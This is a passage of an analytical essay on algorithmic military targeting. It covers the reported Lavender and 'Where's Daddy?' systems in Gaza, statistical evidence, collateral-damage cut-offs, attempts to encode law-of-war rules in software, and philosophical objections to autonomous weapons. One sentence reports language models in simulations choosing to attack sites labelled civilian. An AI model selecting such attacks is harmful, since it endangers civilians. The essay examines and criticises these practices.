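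According to a senior officer whom +972 calls B., the threshold for marking someone as a target depended on how many targets the army wanted that day, although a threshold is supposed to reflect the consequences of a mistake. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the staff to produce more. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, B. said, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data had included civil defence workers too.

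About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The 90% appears to be the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, so it already reflects the base rate. But affiliation with Hamas does not establish that someone fought for it, since Hamas also ran Gaza's police and ministries.

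The 90% figure also applies only to the cut-off in use during the check. Suppose 20,000 people were above that cut-off, 90% of them members, and a lower cut-off added 17,000 people, 60% of them members. Apart from the 90% and the total of 37,000, these numbers are invented. The share of correct flags would fall to 76%, and each newly added person would have only a 60% chance of being a member, even if officers still believed the system was 90% accurate.

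B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. If ten of every 100 flagged people are mistakes and two of those ten are women, this check removes the two women but leaves the eight men, reducing the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the lists and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes, where aircraft then bombed them, usually at night. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. B. said most mistakes occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm how it works. The organization considers phone location too inaccurate to establish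 that a particular person is in a particular place.

### What the military disputes and what later reporting added

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. It told *The Guardian* in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. In a longer account, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence. It says that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack, and that an analyst must assess the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

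The directives don't disprove the testimony, because an army can require an independent assessment while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The denial that any system predicts membership is harder to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had used in 2021. Both statements could be true if that tool wasn't Lavender and was no longer in use.

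The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war and that the tracking lists grew for weeks afterwards. The figure of 37,000 is therefore a count of people the program marked, not of people the army attacked. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, cautions that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

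Later reporting supports parts of the account. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), a separate investigation based on military records and more than 100 interviews traced the wider range of targets to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* relays a *Washington Post* report that soldiers used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with the Lavender database. That would help confirm who was in a house, but not whether that person was a fighter. According to *The Jerusalem Post*, the military told *The Washington Post* that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate.

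In 2026, twenty-four anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel described the bombing of Gaza in the documentary *NAZA*. One said the military had used a 12-year-old girl's phone to confirm that her father was at home, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). Another recalled an air strike on a flat after the father had gone out without his phone. His two daughters were there, and the soldier said both died.

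Yuval Abraham worked on both the film and the 2024 investigation, so the two are not fully independent. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film shows no independent verification, and that its witnesses mostly discuss different subjects and so don't corroborate one another. The film-makers say they checked the testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people.

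Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, concluded in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender systematically violated international law. Their evidence came from earlier journalism. Discussing the paper in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they also cited a manufacturer's figure of 850,000 targets detected by the end of 2025. They took such numbers as a sign that the army had targeted around half or more of Gaza's people and infrastructure. That inference is weak because detecting someone does not mean approving an attack on them.

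Official inquiries have settled little. Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT Haber, relaying another +972 investigation, reported that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026 and that no senior officer had stood trial. It also reported that the army recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after an algorithm had marked them. If so, the army's records could not be used to identify Lavender's mistakes.

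### Whether such a score is evidence about the man

If the officers' account is right, Lavender used facts about each individual, such as his calls, contacts and addresses, whereas the crew in the camp case knew only which group the man came from. But facts about an individual can still be weak evidence against him.

Sensitivity can differ between people even when the same program gives them the same score. Suppose a baker and a civil defence worker both score 95. If the baker were not a member of Hamas, he would probably have no reason to speak to its commanders, and his score would be low, so his high score is sensitive. The civil defence worker's score is not, because he speaks to officials in the Hamas government as part of his job and would score 95 whether or not he fought.

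Smith's account counts more strongly against the program. A source told +972 that "mistakes were treated statistically", and that officers went ahead when unsure about a particular target because the results were good enough overall. If officers expect one flag in ten to be wrong, another wrong flag is not abnormal. The errors had explanations, such as a borrowed telephone or two men with the same name, but these were ordinary circumstances that nobody checked for.

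B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This may be a good reason to restrain the soldier's judgment with statistics, but it doesn't improve the evidence about the civil defence worker.

### The duty to individuate force

Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, has a different objection, based on human rights law. She explains that police officers may use potentially lethal force only if they reasonably believe, in the circumstances at the time, that this particular person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. She calls this the duty to individuate the use of force.

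Brehm's examples include European Court of Human Rights cases on shootings in the buffer zone in Cyprus. She reads them as showing that the authorities must assess each case, even if someone has ignored a warning, is thought to be armed or wears the other side's uniform. The court also condemned East Germany's use of mines and automatic firing devices on its border, along with its categorical orders to stop people from crossing. Brehm argues that a system that sets in advance how to treat everyone who fits a description cannot meet this duty, so a person must be actively engaged in every use of force outside combat. She leaves open one exception, in which a closely supervised system would time the shot at an identified hostage-taker.

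She accepts that the law of war is different because it permits attacks based on status. The duty to individuate therefore does not by itself make it unlawful to score members of an armed group for attack.

The law of war still requires evidence about individuals. An attacker need not show that a fighter is threatening someone now, but must establish that the man is a fighter, and the presumption of civilian status protects each person separately. The law permits attacks on members of Hamas's military wing, but whether being in a WhatsApp group is good evidence of membership is a separate question.

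In a note for Article 36, Brehm argues that targeting by profile can wrong people even when it selects lawful targets. She says the attacker should be able to give a reason for attacking this person that others can understand and challenge. She finds it especially hard to justify selecting people by traits they can't easily change, such as their sex. She also claims that such targeting violates human dignity, an objection that would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

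### Uniforms and other signs of membership

One reply is that all evidence is partly statistical. A court believes a witness because people with good eyesight in good light are usually right. A drone operator recognises a rifle because similar shapes have turned out to be rifles. DNA evidence openly relies on the tiny probability that a stranger would match, yet courts convict people on it. The DNA example defeats any general rule against statistical evidence, but not the sensitivity test, since an innocent person's DNA would almost certainly not have matched. It is harder to reconcile with Smith's view, because a coincidental match needs no special explanation.

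Defenders of profiles also point out that a uniform identifies its wearer as a member of a group. A soldier who fires at someone in uniform 300 metres away usually knows nothing else about that person. The defenders argue that if firing on that basis is acceptable, relying on a score that is right just as often should be too.

| Evidence that a man is a fighter | Did his being a fighter cause it? | Would it probably be absent if he were a civilian? | Would an error need a special explanation? |
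|---|---|---|---|
| He came from a camp where 99% of the men fight | Perhaps, but labourers are there too | No | No |
| A clear video shows him firing a mortar at troops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He wears the enemy's uniform | Yes | Yes, in most wars | Yes |
| He has a high score based on calls and contacts | Depends on the features | Depends on his job and family | Not if one flag in ten is wrong |

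A uniform does well on all three tests, so the objection to bare statistics doesn't apply to it, even if it is no more accurate than a program. A program could be right as often as a soldier who looks for uniforms and still concentrate its errors on people who had no way to avoid suspicion.

Brehm's contrast between insignia and fixed traits suggests another difference, which is that the wearer chose the uniform as a public sign. The law requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, and everyone knows what the sign means. But choice can't be the whole explanation, since the enemy may attack even a conscript who wears his uniform only to avoid prison. A fighter also can't gain immunity by dressing as a civilian, because that would reward him for endangering the real civilians around him.

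It seems more important that civilians can avoid the sign. A shopkeeper knows not to wear an enemy uniform and can easily avoid doing so. He doesn't know that a second-hand phone may raise his score, and he can't stop moving house if bombs keep destroying his homes. If the army published the list of suspicious features, fighters would avoid them too. A secret profile, however accurate, therefore can't protect civilians as a uniform does.

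An attacker can still identify fighters who wear no uniform by what they do, such as carrying explosives to a road or giving orders to a mortar crew. Civilians can avoid doing these things, and this conduct bears more directly on the legal test than a person's contacts do.

### What a formula would need besides a high probability

If the objection holds, a formula needs a separate test of what the evidence adds about the individual. One candidate is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if he is a fighter with how probable it is if he is a civilian. In the camp case, the odds are 99 to 1 before the crew sees the man, and seeing him walk down a road changes nothing, so the ratio is 1. In a district where 2% of adults are fighters, the evidence must be 931 (19 × 49) times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian to bring the probability to 0.95. The rule could then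 be

attack only if P(lawful target | evidence) ≥ t and the likelihood ratio ≥ r

With t at 0.95 and r at 100, the rule forbids attacking the man from the camp and permits an attack in the district.

The ratio must also compare him with the right civilians. Suppose a certain pattern of calls is found in 90% of fighters, 0.1% of all civilians and 30% of civil defence workers. The ratio is 900 against civilians in general but only 3 against civil defence workers. If the man might be a civil defence worker, the relevant ratio is 3. But he may also be a fighter's cousin or have bought a used telephone, and someone has to decide which of these groups to compare him with.

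A strict minimum for r would also forbid some attacks that armies regard as routine. Brehm discusses sentry guns in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Defenders of these guns argue that anyone who enters the zone must be a combatant. Their case rests almost entirely on the base rate, since the gun detects only a human shape. Brehm notes that North Korean defectors and a South Korean civilian have crossed the zone. A rule that required evidence about each person would protect such people, but it could also prevent soldiers in a trench from firing at figures approaching in the dark. An exception for such places would have to specify how empty of civilians they must be and for how long.

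The builders would also need to leave out features that civilians can't avoid or that have no connection with the legal definition of a fighter. Just before an attack, the program would have to link the evidence to the person in view, not just to a phone. It would also need to look for innocent explanations, such as a shared name, a job in the police or a phone that had changed hands.

These checks take time, though perhaps not an impossible amount. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Working eight hours a day, 100 analysts could finish the longer review in a little over three weeks. An analyst would then have to check again who was carrying the telephone on the night of the strike.

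## Whether the rules of targeting can be written as code

A programmer can write a rule that checks for a shared name or a borrowed telephone. Roboticists and lawyers have tried to write such rules for much more of targeting, including the limit on harm to civilians.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" in 2009 with money from the US Army. They took the name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Their governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon. It works in five steps:

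1. The drone's sensors label each object, for example as a combatant, and attach a figure for certainty. The attack goes no further unless that figure passes a threshold that people set for the mission.
2. The governor turns data about the scene into statements such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the mission's rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
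4. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, the drone holds fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for an effective combination that does the least harm to civilians and buildings, then compares that harm with a table.

The table ranks military necessity from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits only attacks with no collateral damage, level 2 permits low damage, levels 3 and 4 permit medium damage, and level 5 permits high damage. Arkin's team described the entries as purely hypothetical, but anyone building such a system would have to choose some. Under these entries, no attack on a level 5 target can be excessive, because "high" is the top category of damage.

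The team demonstrated the governor in two simulations. In one, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because its list classifies cemeteries as cultural landmarks. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, that prohibition would not have applied. In the other simulation, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare the hospital and the flats but might kill the people in the taxi.

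Arkin's design starts working only after another part of the system has identified who is a combatant. His team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, though they expected it to become possible. People have to supply the level of military necessity, the map of hospitals and landmarks, and the threshold for certainty. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the design, because researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

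### A commander's checks in software

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed a fuller design that would take over all of a commander's legal tests, from choosing between targets to comparing weapons. They did not build it or say how feasible each part would be.

In this design, neural networks would list the possible actions, predict the results of each with their probabilities, and rate those results. Explicit rules would then apply the legal tests, so a person could check why an action passed or failed.

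Most of the difficulty is in the ratings. Human annotators would score a large number of possible results for values such as military advantage and the lives of civilians. A regression, which fits a function to examples, would learn to predict the scores that annotators would give to new results. Multiplying scores by probabilities gives an expected military advantage, M, and an expected civilian harm, H, for every action. The program removes actions that break a weapons treaty, miss the commander's goals or do more harm than necessary. It also removes any that fail the proportionality test:

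H / M ≤ k

This is the condition H ≤ k × M again. The program ranks whatever is left by military advantage.

Suppose the man on the country road is a fighter, and the missile still has a 0.3 chance of killing each of the two children. If the annotators score a child's death at 10 and the loss of one enemy fighter at 4, H is 6, M is 4 and the ratio is 1.5. With k at 1, the missile fails the test. If another group of annotators scores the fighter at 8, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the missile passes. Even if an official sets k carefully, the result can still depend on who did the scoring.

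Kwik and colleagues concede that distinguishing combatants from civilians may be very difficult to implement, and they expect easier tasks, such as distinguishing military from civilian aircraft, to come first. They acknowledge that commanders don't put numbers on advantage or harm, but their program would have to.

Even a plain rule is easy to mistranslate into code. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can choose between objectives that offer a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The formula in the paper compares two targets. It selects the first if the advantages are similar and the first would harm fewer civilians, and otherwise it selects the second, even when the advantages are not similar. As printed, the formula would reject a target with a military advantage of 10 and one expected civilian death in favor of one with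 an advantage of 2 and eight expected deaths, if the program listed the better target first. The mistake is easy to fix, and a lawyer can find it, which would be much harder if it lay in the weights of a neural network.

### Uniforms and parachutes

The rule about uniforms is the easiest to code of the rules on whom a force may attack. It has exceptions for medical staff, chaplains and people who are *hors de combat*. Additional Protocol I adds one for anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but not for airborne troops. If two soldiers in the same uniform are descending under similar parachutes, the program therefore has to determine why each of them jumped. Still, the list of exceptions is short and lawyers broadly agree on it, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in recognising whom it covers.

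MacIntosh (2016), a philosopher who defends automating law in general, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that perception is the hard part for a machine, while legal reasoning is comparatively easy once the machine has a description of the facts. Tax software, for instance, can calculate what someone owes, but getting a machine to recognise a signature on a cheque is much harder.

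An example in Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, suggests that perception and reasoning can't be neatly separated. Soldiers are about to enter a compound after a false tip about insurgents. Boys wearing the kirpan, a dagger that Sikhs carry for religious reasons, run towards the gate after a ball. Their father runs after them, shouting in a language the soldiers don't understand. The scene can accurately be described as armed people rushing at a patrol or as a frightened father trying to keep his children away from danger. A rule about armed people who approach gives the right answer only if the system has already chosen the better description, and making that choice requires most of the judgment.

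Wagner considered this far beyond the robotics of 2012. Image-recognition software has improved greatly since, and a current program might well recognise a ball game. It would have learned from examples, though, because nobody has written a usable definition of children at play.

### Surrender and incapacity

The rule on people who are *hors de combat* also looks like code, and Arkin's governor has a line for it. If an identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the program changes the person's status and signals friendly forces to take the person prisoner. The line can be short because the program receives "surrendered" and "wounded" as inputs and doesn't have to determine whether they are true.

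A soldier has to clearly express an intention to surrender, but no treaty lists the gestures that count as clear. Soldiers raise their hands, throw down their rifles, wave a shirt or lie face down. One man in a group may raise his hands while another keeps firing. A programmer could list 20 gestures and still miss one that a soldier improvises. A classifier trained on many examples might do better because it can respond to gestures that resemble those examples.

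The rule protecting incapacitated soldiers is even harder to write as code. An enemy may attack a sleeping soldier, but not one left unconscious by a wound. On a thermal camera, both appear as warm, motionless figures. An observer might identify the wounded soldier by blood on the ground, an explosion ten minutes earlier, or the way his comrades behave around him. Software could use the same clues, but the rule doesn't specify which ones matter or how much.

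*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers such objections by pointing out that distinction mainly regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. An artillery shell cannot recognise a surrender either, yet a commander may lawfully fire it. By the same reasoning, a commander could use drones that can't recognise wounded soldiers in the first minute of an attack on a fortified position, when nobody there is wounded yet, but not an hour later. The reply is reasonable for weapons that attack an area from a distance. It is less convincing for a small drone that hunts individuals, because its camera may be a few metres from a man with his hands up, and sparing him is then feasible, as it never was for a distant gun crew.

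### Estimating how many civilians an attack will kill

Proportionality starts with a calculation that armed forces call collateral damage estimation. The American method has up to five levels. Analysts first identify the target and any civilian buildings near it, then compare the distance to those buildings with the radius of the weapon's effects. If a building is within that radius, they consider a smaller weapon, another fuse or a different angle of attack. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) gives an example from American doctrine in which an enemy armoured vehicle is at a school. A Hellfire missile would destroy the vehicle and spare the school, but a 450-kilogram bomb could destroy both.

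The analysts estimate casualties only if civilians remain at risk. In an invented example, a blast would reach 1,000 square metres of a block of flats. A planning table lists four people per 100 square metres at night, and the method applies a death rate of 25% to people within reach. The estimate is 10 × 4 × 0.25, or 10 deaths. If the table lists one person per 100 square metres during working hours, the estimate for an attack at noon is 2.5 deaths.

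Engineers can test the blast estimate by comparing predicted damage with real damage. The number of people inside is less certain. Officers told +972 Magazine, in its investigation of Lavender, that Israeli software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had since left. If half the population had gone, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten. To save time, the army did not watch the houses to check.

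Averaging the remaining population across all the houses in an area can underestimate how many people are in a targeted house, because families tend to leave together. If 50 of 100 ten-person families have gone, the average is five people per house, but half the houses hold ten and the other half are empty. An attacker who strikes after a signal that the father has come home is selecting houses where people stayed, so the true figure is likely to be nearer ten. The estimate is then wrong by a factor of about two, and this error arises before anyone judges how many deaths are too many.

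### Cut-off values

A force can then set a non-combatant cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the United States and its allies developed the concept in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq partly because commanders needed a rule they could apply quickly and still follow under the stress of battle.

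| Force and campaign | Target | Reported number of expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Iraq, 2003 | Any | 30 or more required approval from the defence secretary or the president |
| United States, against the Islamic State group | Low-level commander | Typically 0 |
| United States | Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| Israel, Gaza, first weeks of the war in 2023 | Junior Hamas operative | Up to 15 or 20 permitted |
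| Israel, Gaza | Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100, authorised on several occasions |

The figure for 2003 comes from Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon at the time. The other American figures come from Peter Gersten, a general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State group. The Israeli figures come from the officers who spoke to +972. The Israeli military told *The Guardian* that its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike. *The National* reports that the United States used cut-off values from 2001 to 2018, then abandoned them.

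A cut-off for expected civilian deaths determines who decides on an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. If the cut-off is 30, a local commander could approve a strike expected to kill 29 civilians in order to destroy one lorry, although the harm would plainly be excessive. A strike expected to kill 31 might be lawful if it stopped a missile attack on a city, but a higher authority would have to decide on it.

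The numbers that the Israeli officers described seem to have worked differently. The officers remember them as the number of civilians they were allowed to kill, and a number used that way becomes a value for k. It treats the death of one junior fighter as worth up to 20 civilian lives. By that standard the missile on the country road would be proportionate, because its 0.6 expected deaths are less than a thirtieth of the 20 allowed. Lawfare notes that humanitarians are uneasy about declaring any number of civilian deaths acceptable in advance, and they have good reason to be when a limit on a commander's authority becomes a general permission.

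### What "excessive" compares

Analysts estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. Judging whether that is too many requires comparing the deaths with the military advantage. In *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, Sari lists how to quantify and compare the two among the questions lawyers have long debated. Wagner quotes the military lawyer William Fenrick, who thought no reasonably exact equation was possible because civilian losses and military advantage are dissimilar quantities.

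Quantities of different kinds can still form a ratio, as distance and time do in speed. But someone has to choose the threshold k above which H/M is excessive, just as a legislature has to set a speed limit. Military advantage, unlike distance, also has no unit. If a headquarters raises its rating of an enemy radio mast from 2 to 4, the ratio halves although nothing on the ground has changed. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, what counts as excessive also depends on the quality of the intelligence and the available alternatives, so even a well-chosen k might suit one strike on the mast but not another.

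The legal scholar Luigi Daniele has proposed a reading of "incidental" civilian harm that would be easier to program. As Sari summarises it, harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. An attack expected to affect as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives, or more, would be indiscriminate whatever its advantage. This would rule out an attack on one fighter that was expected to harm twenty civilians. Sari rejects this reading because, in his view, "incidental" means an undesired consequence of attacking a military objective and implies no ratio, and because states don't follow such a limit in practice.

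The drafting history helps explain why the proportionality rule contains no number. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some, including Romania and Poland, opposed any rule on proportionality because it would in effect permit attacks that killed civilians. Others replied that no army would obey a ban on all civilian harm where soldiers and civilians were mixed together. The delegates agreed on a limit but left its level open, so a programmer who needs a level has to choose one.

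No one can recover it from the results of a war either. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains that the law assesses each attack on the information reasonably available at the time. A campaign with two civilians killed for every fighter may consist of attacks that were all proportionate, or of many careful attacks and a few outrageous ones.

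Defenders of a formula can reply that commanders weigh civilian deaths against the value of a target anyway. An officer who approves a strike expected to kill three civilians has judged that the target is worth those deaths, whether or not he records the judgment. If he records it, a lawyer or a minister can ask why he accepted three deaths and not one, and check whether he accepted the same number last week for a similar target.

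This is the best argument for putting a number on proportionality, but it depends on who gets to see the number. The public knows the Israeli figures only because officers spoke to journalists. Others can also review reasoning that contains no numbers. Wagner describes a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. He reasoned that armed insurgents had come and gone openly, so the civilians should have known that it was a target. A critic can see where this reasoning goes wrong even though the general gave no ratio. Wagner uses the case to argue that if a senior general can apply the law so questionably, it is unclear whose analysis should go into the code. If the code contained a mistake like his, it would affect every compound the program assessed, though an inspector who found it could correct it everywhere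 at once.

### Whether any rules could capture moral judgment

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered a more general argument against leaving such decisions to machines. They wanted an objection that better sensors could not remove. It rests on three premises:

1. Right action in war requires moral judgment.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgment.
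3. Machines can only follow rules.

If all three are true, a machine acting on its own can't do what right action in war requires. Purves and his colleagues regard this as a strong but not absolute reason against autonomous weapons. They accept that a large enough moral benefit could outweigh it, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes.

One argument against rules draws on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. On his view, the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a man is running counts in favour of shooting him if he is heading for a machine gun, but not if he is heading for a wounded child.

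The argument also works on less radical views than Dancy's. Brad Hooker believes that morality consists of rules, but he holds that seeing whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination. Adding a rule about when to apply the first one doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone has to apply the new rule too.

**Learned systems.** The claim that machines only follow rules fits Arkin's governor, whose prohibitions someone programmed in, better than it fits a neural network. Nobody has written adequate rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, yet networks learn to recognise cats from labelled examples. MacIntosh suggests that a robot could acquire moral expertise in the same way, by copying people's unsystematic moral reactions.

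Purves and his colleagues could answer that a trained network still follows rules, since the computer adds and multiplies exactly as its program requires. But McDowell used "rule" much more narrowly, to mean a principle that one person could state and another could apply, and a learned system doesn't merely follow rules of that kind. If "rule" is taken in the wider sense, the claim that no rules can capture moral judgment needs a new argument, because McDowell and Dancy show at most that nobody can state such rules. The argument seems to work only if "rules" changes its meaning between the premises.

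This leaves the conclusion unproven but does not refute it. A network needs to learn from cases with agreed answers, and lawyers agree on few hard cases of proportionality. A network is also least reliable on cases unlike its examples, which is where McDowell expected a written code to fail. The language models in Drinkall's simulations had learned from text, without a code of targeting rules, and still selected attacks on sites that the menu labelled as civilian. Purves and his colleagues could also say that real judgment requires consciousness or practical wisdom, so a machine that gave the right answers would still lack judgment. That objection is about acting for the right reasons rather than about codifiability.

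Acting rightly in war as a whole clearly requires moral judgment, but some tasks within it may not. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to recognise a missile and hit it. MacIntosh points out that people already divide moral labour. A private does not have a general's responsibilities, and an expert at gathering evidence doesn't need to know how to select a jury. A machine would likewise need only the competence its own part requires.

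This works well when the target is an object and nobody is near it. When the target is a person, the task stays narrow only while someone else's answers to the other questions remain true. Suppose a commander confirms that a trench contains only enemy soldiers and sends a drone to attack anyone there in uniform. Ten minutes later, two of the soldiers are badly wounded and a medic is treating them. The drone's instructions haven't changed, but following them now requires judgments it wasn't equipped to make. Purves and his colleagues could fairly say that the moral judgment was always necessary and that the commander made it in advance. If so, their argument limits how long and how widely a machine may act on that judgment, but doesn't rule out machines altogether.

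### Whether the rule of law favours automation

MacIntosh thinks the similarity between law and software is a reason to welcome automation. The rule of law, he argues, means deciding cases by principles that are applied impartially and for everyone's benefit. Human officials are partial, tired and weak-willed, whereas programmers can take their time and have colleagues, judges and interest groups check the result. He concludes that a commitment to the rule of law requires automating as much of it as possible. One of his examples is a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use any weapons it supplies for revenge. The government could instead program autonomous weapons, which might win the war without massacres.

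He recognises that this may depend on what law is. What he calls the rote conception treats law as unambiguous rules that officials apply literally, while the deliberation conception treats it as a continuing argument about inherently ambiguous rules. The word "excessive" fits the deliberation conception much better.

MacIntosh believes a machine could do even that. It would randomly pick one of the interpretations the parties propose, search past cases for statements that support it, and present them as an argument. If it found no support, it would try another. Since book law and case law can usually support several readings, he expects that people who didn't know about the random choice would find the verdict plausible.

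Choosing at random when the law supports either answer is hard to accept for targeting. Suppose two crews propose strikes with the same military advantage and the same ten expected deaths, and a lawyer could defend either allowing or forbidding them. A random choice might permit one strike and forbid the other, although treating like cases alike is a large part of what people value in the rule of law. The machine could treat its first answer as a precedent, but that rule would still have been chosen at random. If the doubt is about whether a person is a civilian, the law already presumes that they are, so no random choice is needed.

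MacIntosh also imagines a program called "WebGeneral". Platoon leaders would answer its questions about the danger to soldiers and civilians and the importance of the target, and it would authorise or refuse the mission. The program might treat identical answers identically, but a platoon leader who wants the mission can rate the target as very important, just as an officer could assign level 5 to a convoy in Arkin's table. Automation removes bias from the step after the rating, but much of the bias would enter through the rating itself.

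His most radical suggestion is that law might adapt to the machine. If a crude program gave results that people could accept, they might learn that the law had never been as precise as they imagined, and their conception of it could change. Kwik and colleagues start from the opposite principle, that new weapons must conform to existing law. Their principle is safer for targeting. If "excessive" came to mean whatever a five-level table forbids, an attacker could ignore any consideration the table left out, and the civilians affected would have had no part in the change.

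MacIntosh comes closer to Purves and his colleagues on one point. He concedes that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a robot that obeyed blindly would not fully understand law. A machine would also need to take part in morality to take a full part in law. He thinks sufficiently advanced machines might do so, but such a machine would no longer just be applying a set of programmed rules by rote.

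### An "irreducible" law of war

Kalpouzos (2020) makes a legal version of the objection in *Double Elevation*, arguing that if lawyers accept that an algorithm can replace judgment, law ends up serving mechanisation. He places autonomous weapons in a long history of armed forces using technology to raise themselves above their enemies and above themselves. They distance themselves from the enemy physically and by claiming moral and civilisational superiority. Their attempt to rise above themselves expresses a belief in rational improvement, which now includes the hope that a machine will judge better than a person.

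Kalpouzos thinks that neither asking whether autonomous weapons comply with the law nor calling for a ban gives law a meaningful role. He turns instead to an old philosophical critique of artificial intelligence, most closely associated with Hubert Dreyfus, which holds that machines are dangerous because they understand too little, not because they know everything. Kalpouzos wants a law of war that no algorithm can replace because it includes subjectivity, emotion and imagination, and depends on the judgment of a person in a particular situation who uses violence on behalf of a community.

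This account fits the rule on excessive harm better than it fits the exception for parachutists, which a programmer can copy into code with little loss. It also describes what law should be, so it can't by itself show that software would give worse answers. Emotion can impair judgment as well as improve it, as the officer known as B. suggested when he said he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend.

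In a related criticism, Heller (2023) argues that those who say machines can't comply with the law because they lack human understanding have in mind an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on his article, replies that critics don't need this ideal, because the law was made with human capacities and limits in mind. It may therefore suit humans in a way it doesn't suit machines.

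The wording of the rules gives this reply some support. Drafters could leave "clearly", "feasible" and "excessive" without exact definitions because they expected readers to know roughly what these words require. A hand-coded program lacks this knowledge, but a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may have acquired some of it. Only tests on cases outside its training data could show how much.

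## Whether a correct formula would be enough

Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners hold that letting a formula decide would be wrong even if engineers and lawyers overcame all these difficulties. Such a formula would select only lawful targets, correctly predict whom else a strike would hurt, and always give the answer a good lawyer would give with all the facts. They would still object if the man on the country road really were an insurgent with a rifle, nobody were walking behind him, and the formula returned "attack".

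Much depends on how the formula's output is used. A drone may fire by itself, an operator may press a button every time the screen shows "attack", or an officer may treat the output as evidence, look at the footage and decide for herself. If the combatant is killed in the same way in each case, an objection that applies to the drone but not to the officer must be about how the decision was made.

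### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser designed their second argument of 2015 for a machine whose moral decisions are as good as a person's. It has three premises:

1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a fighter who threatens others.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.
3. A machine has no such states.

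A machine could therefore select the right person and still kill him for no reason. Someone who thinks that advanced AI systems have beliefs could reject the third premise, but a targeting formula may be only a few lines of arithmetic, too simple to have beliefs.

The first premise needs support, because a dead fighter is no better off if his killer had good motives. Purves and his colleagues describe a man who hates an ethnic group and enlists to kill its members legally. He may never shoot an unlawful target, yet something seems wrong with what he does. They also imagine a government that fills its army with sociopaths who obey the law of war but aren't moved by moral reasons. Every army recruits a few sociopaths by accident, but doing so as a policy is disturbing. Purves and his colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons would be a similar policy.

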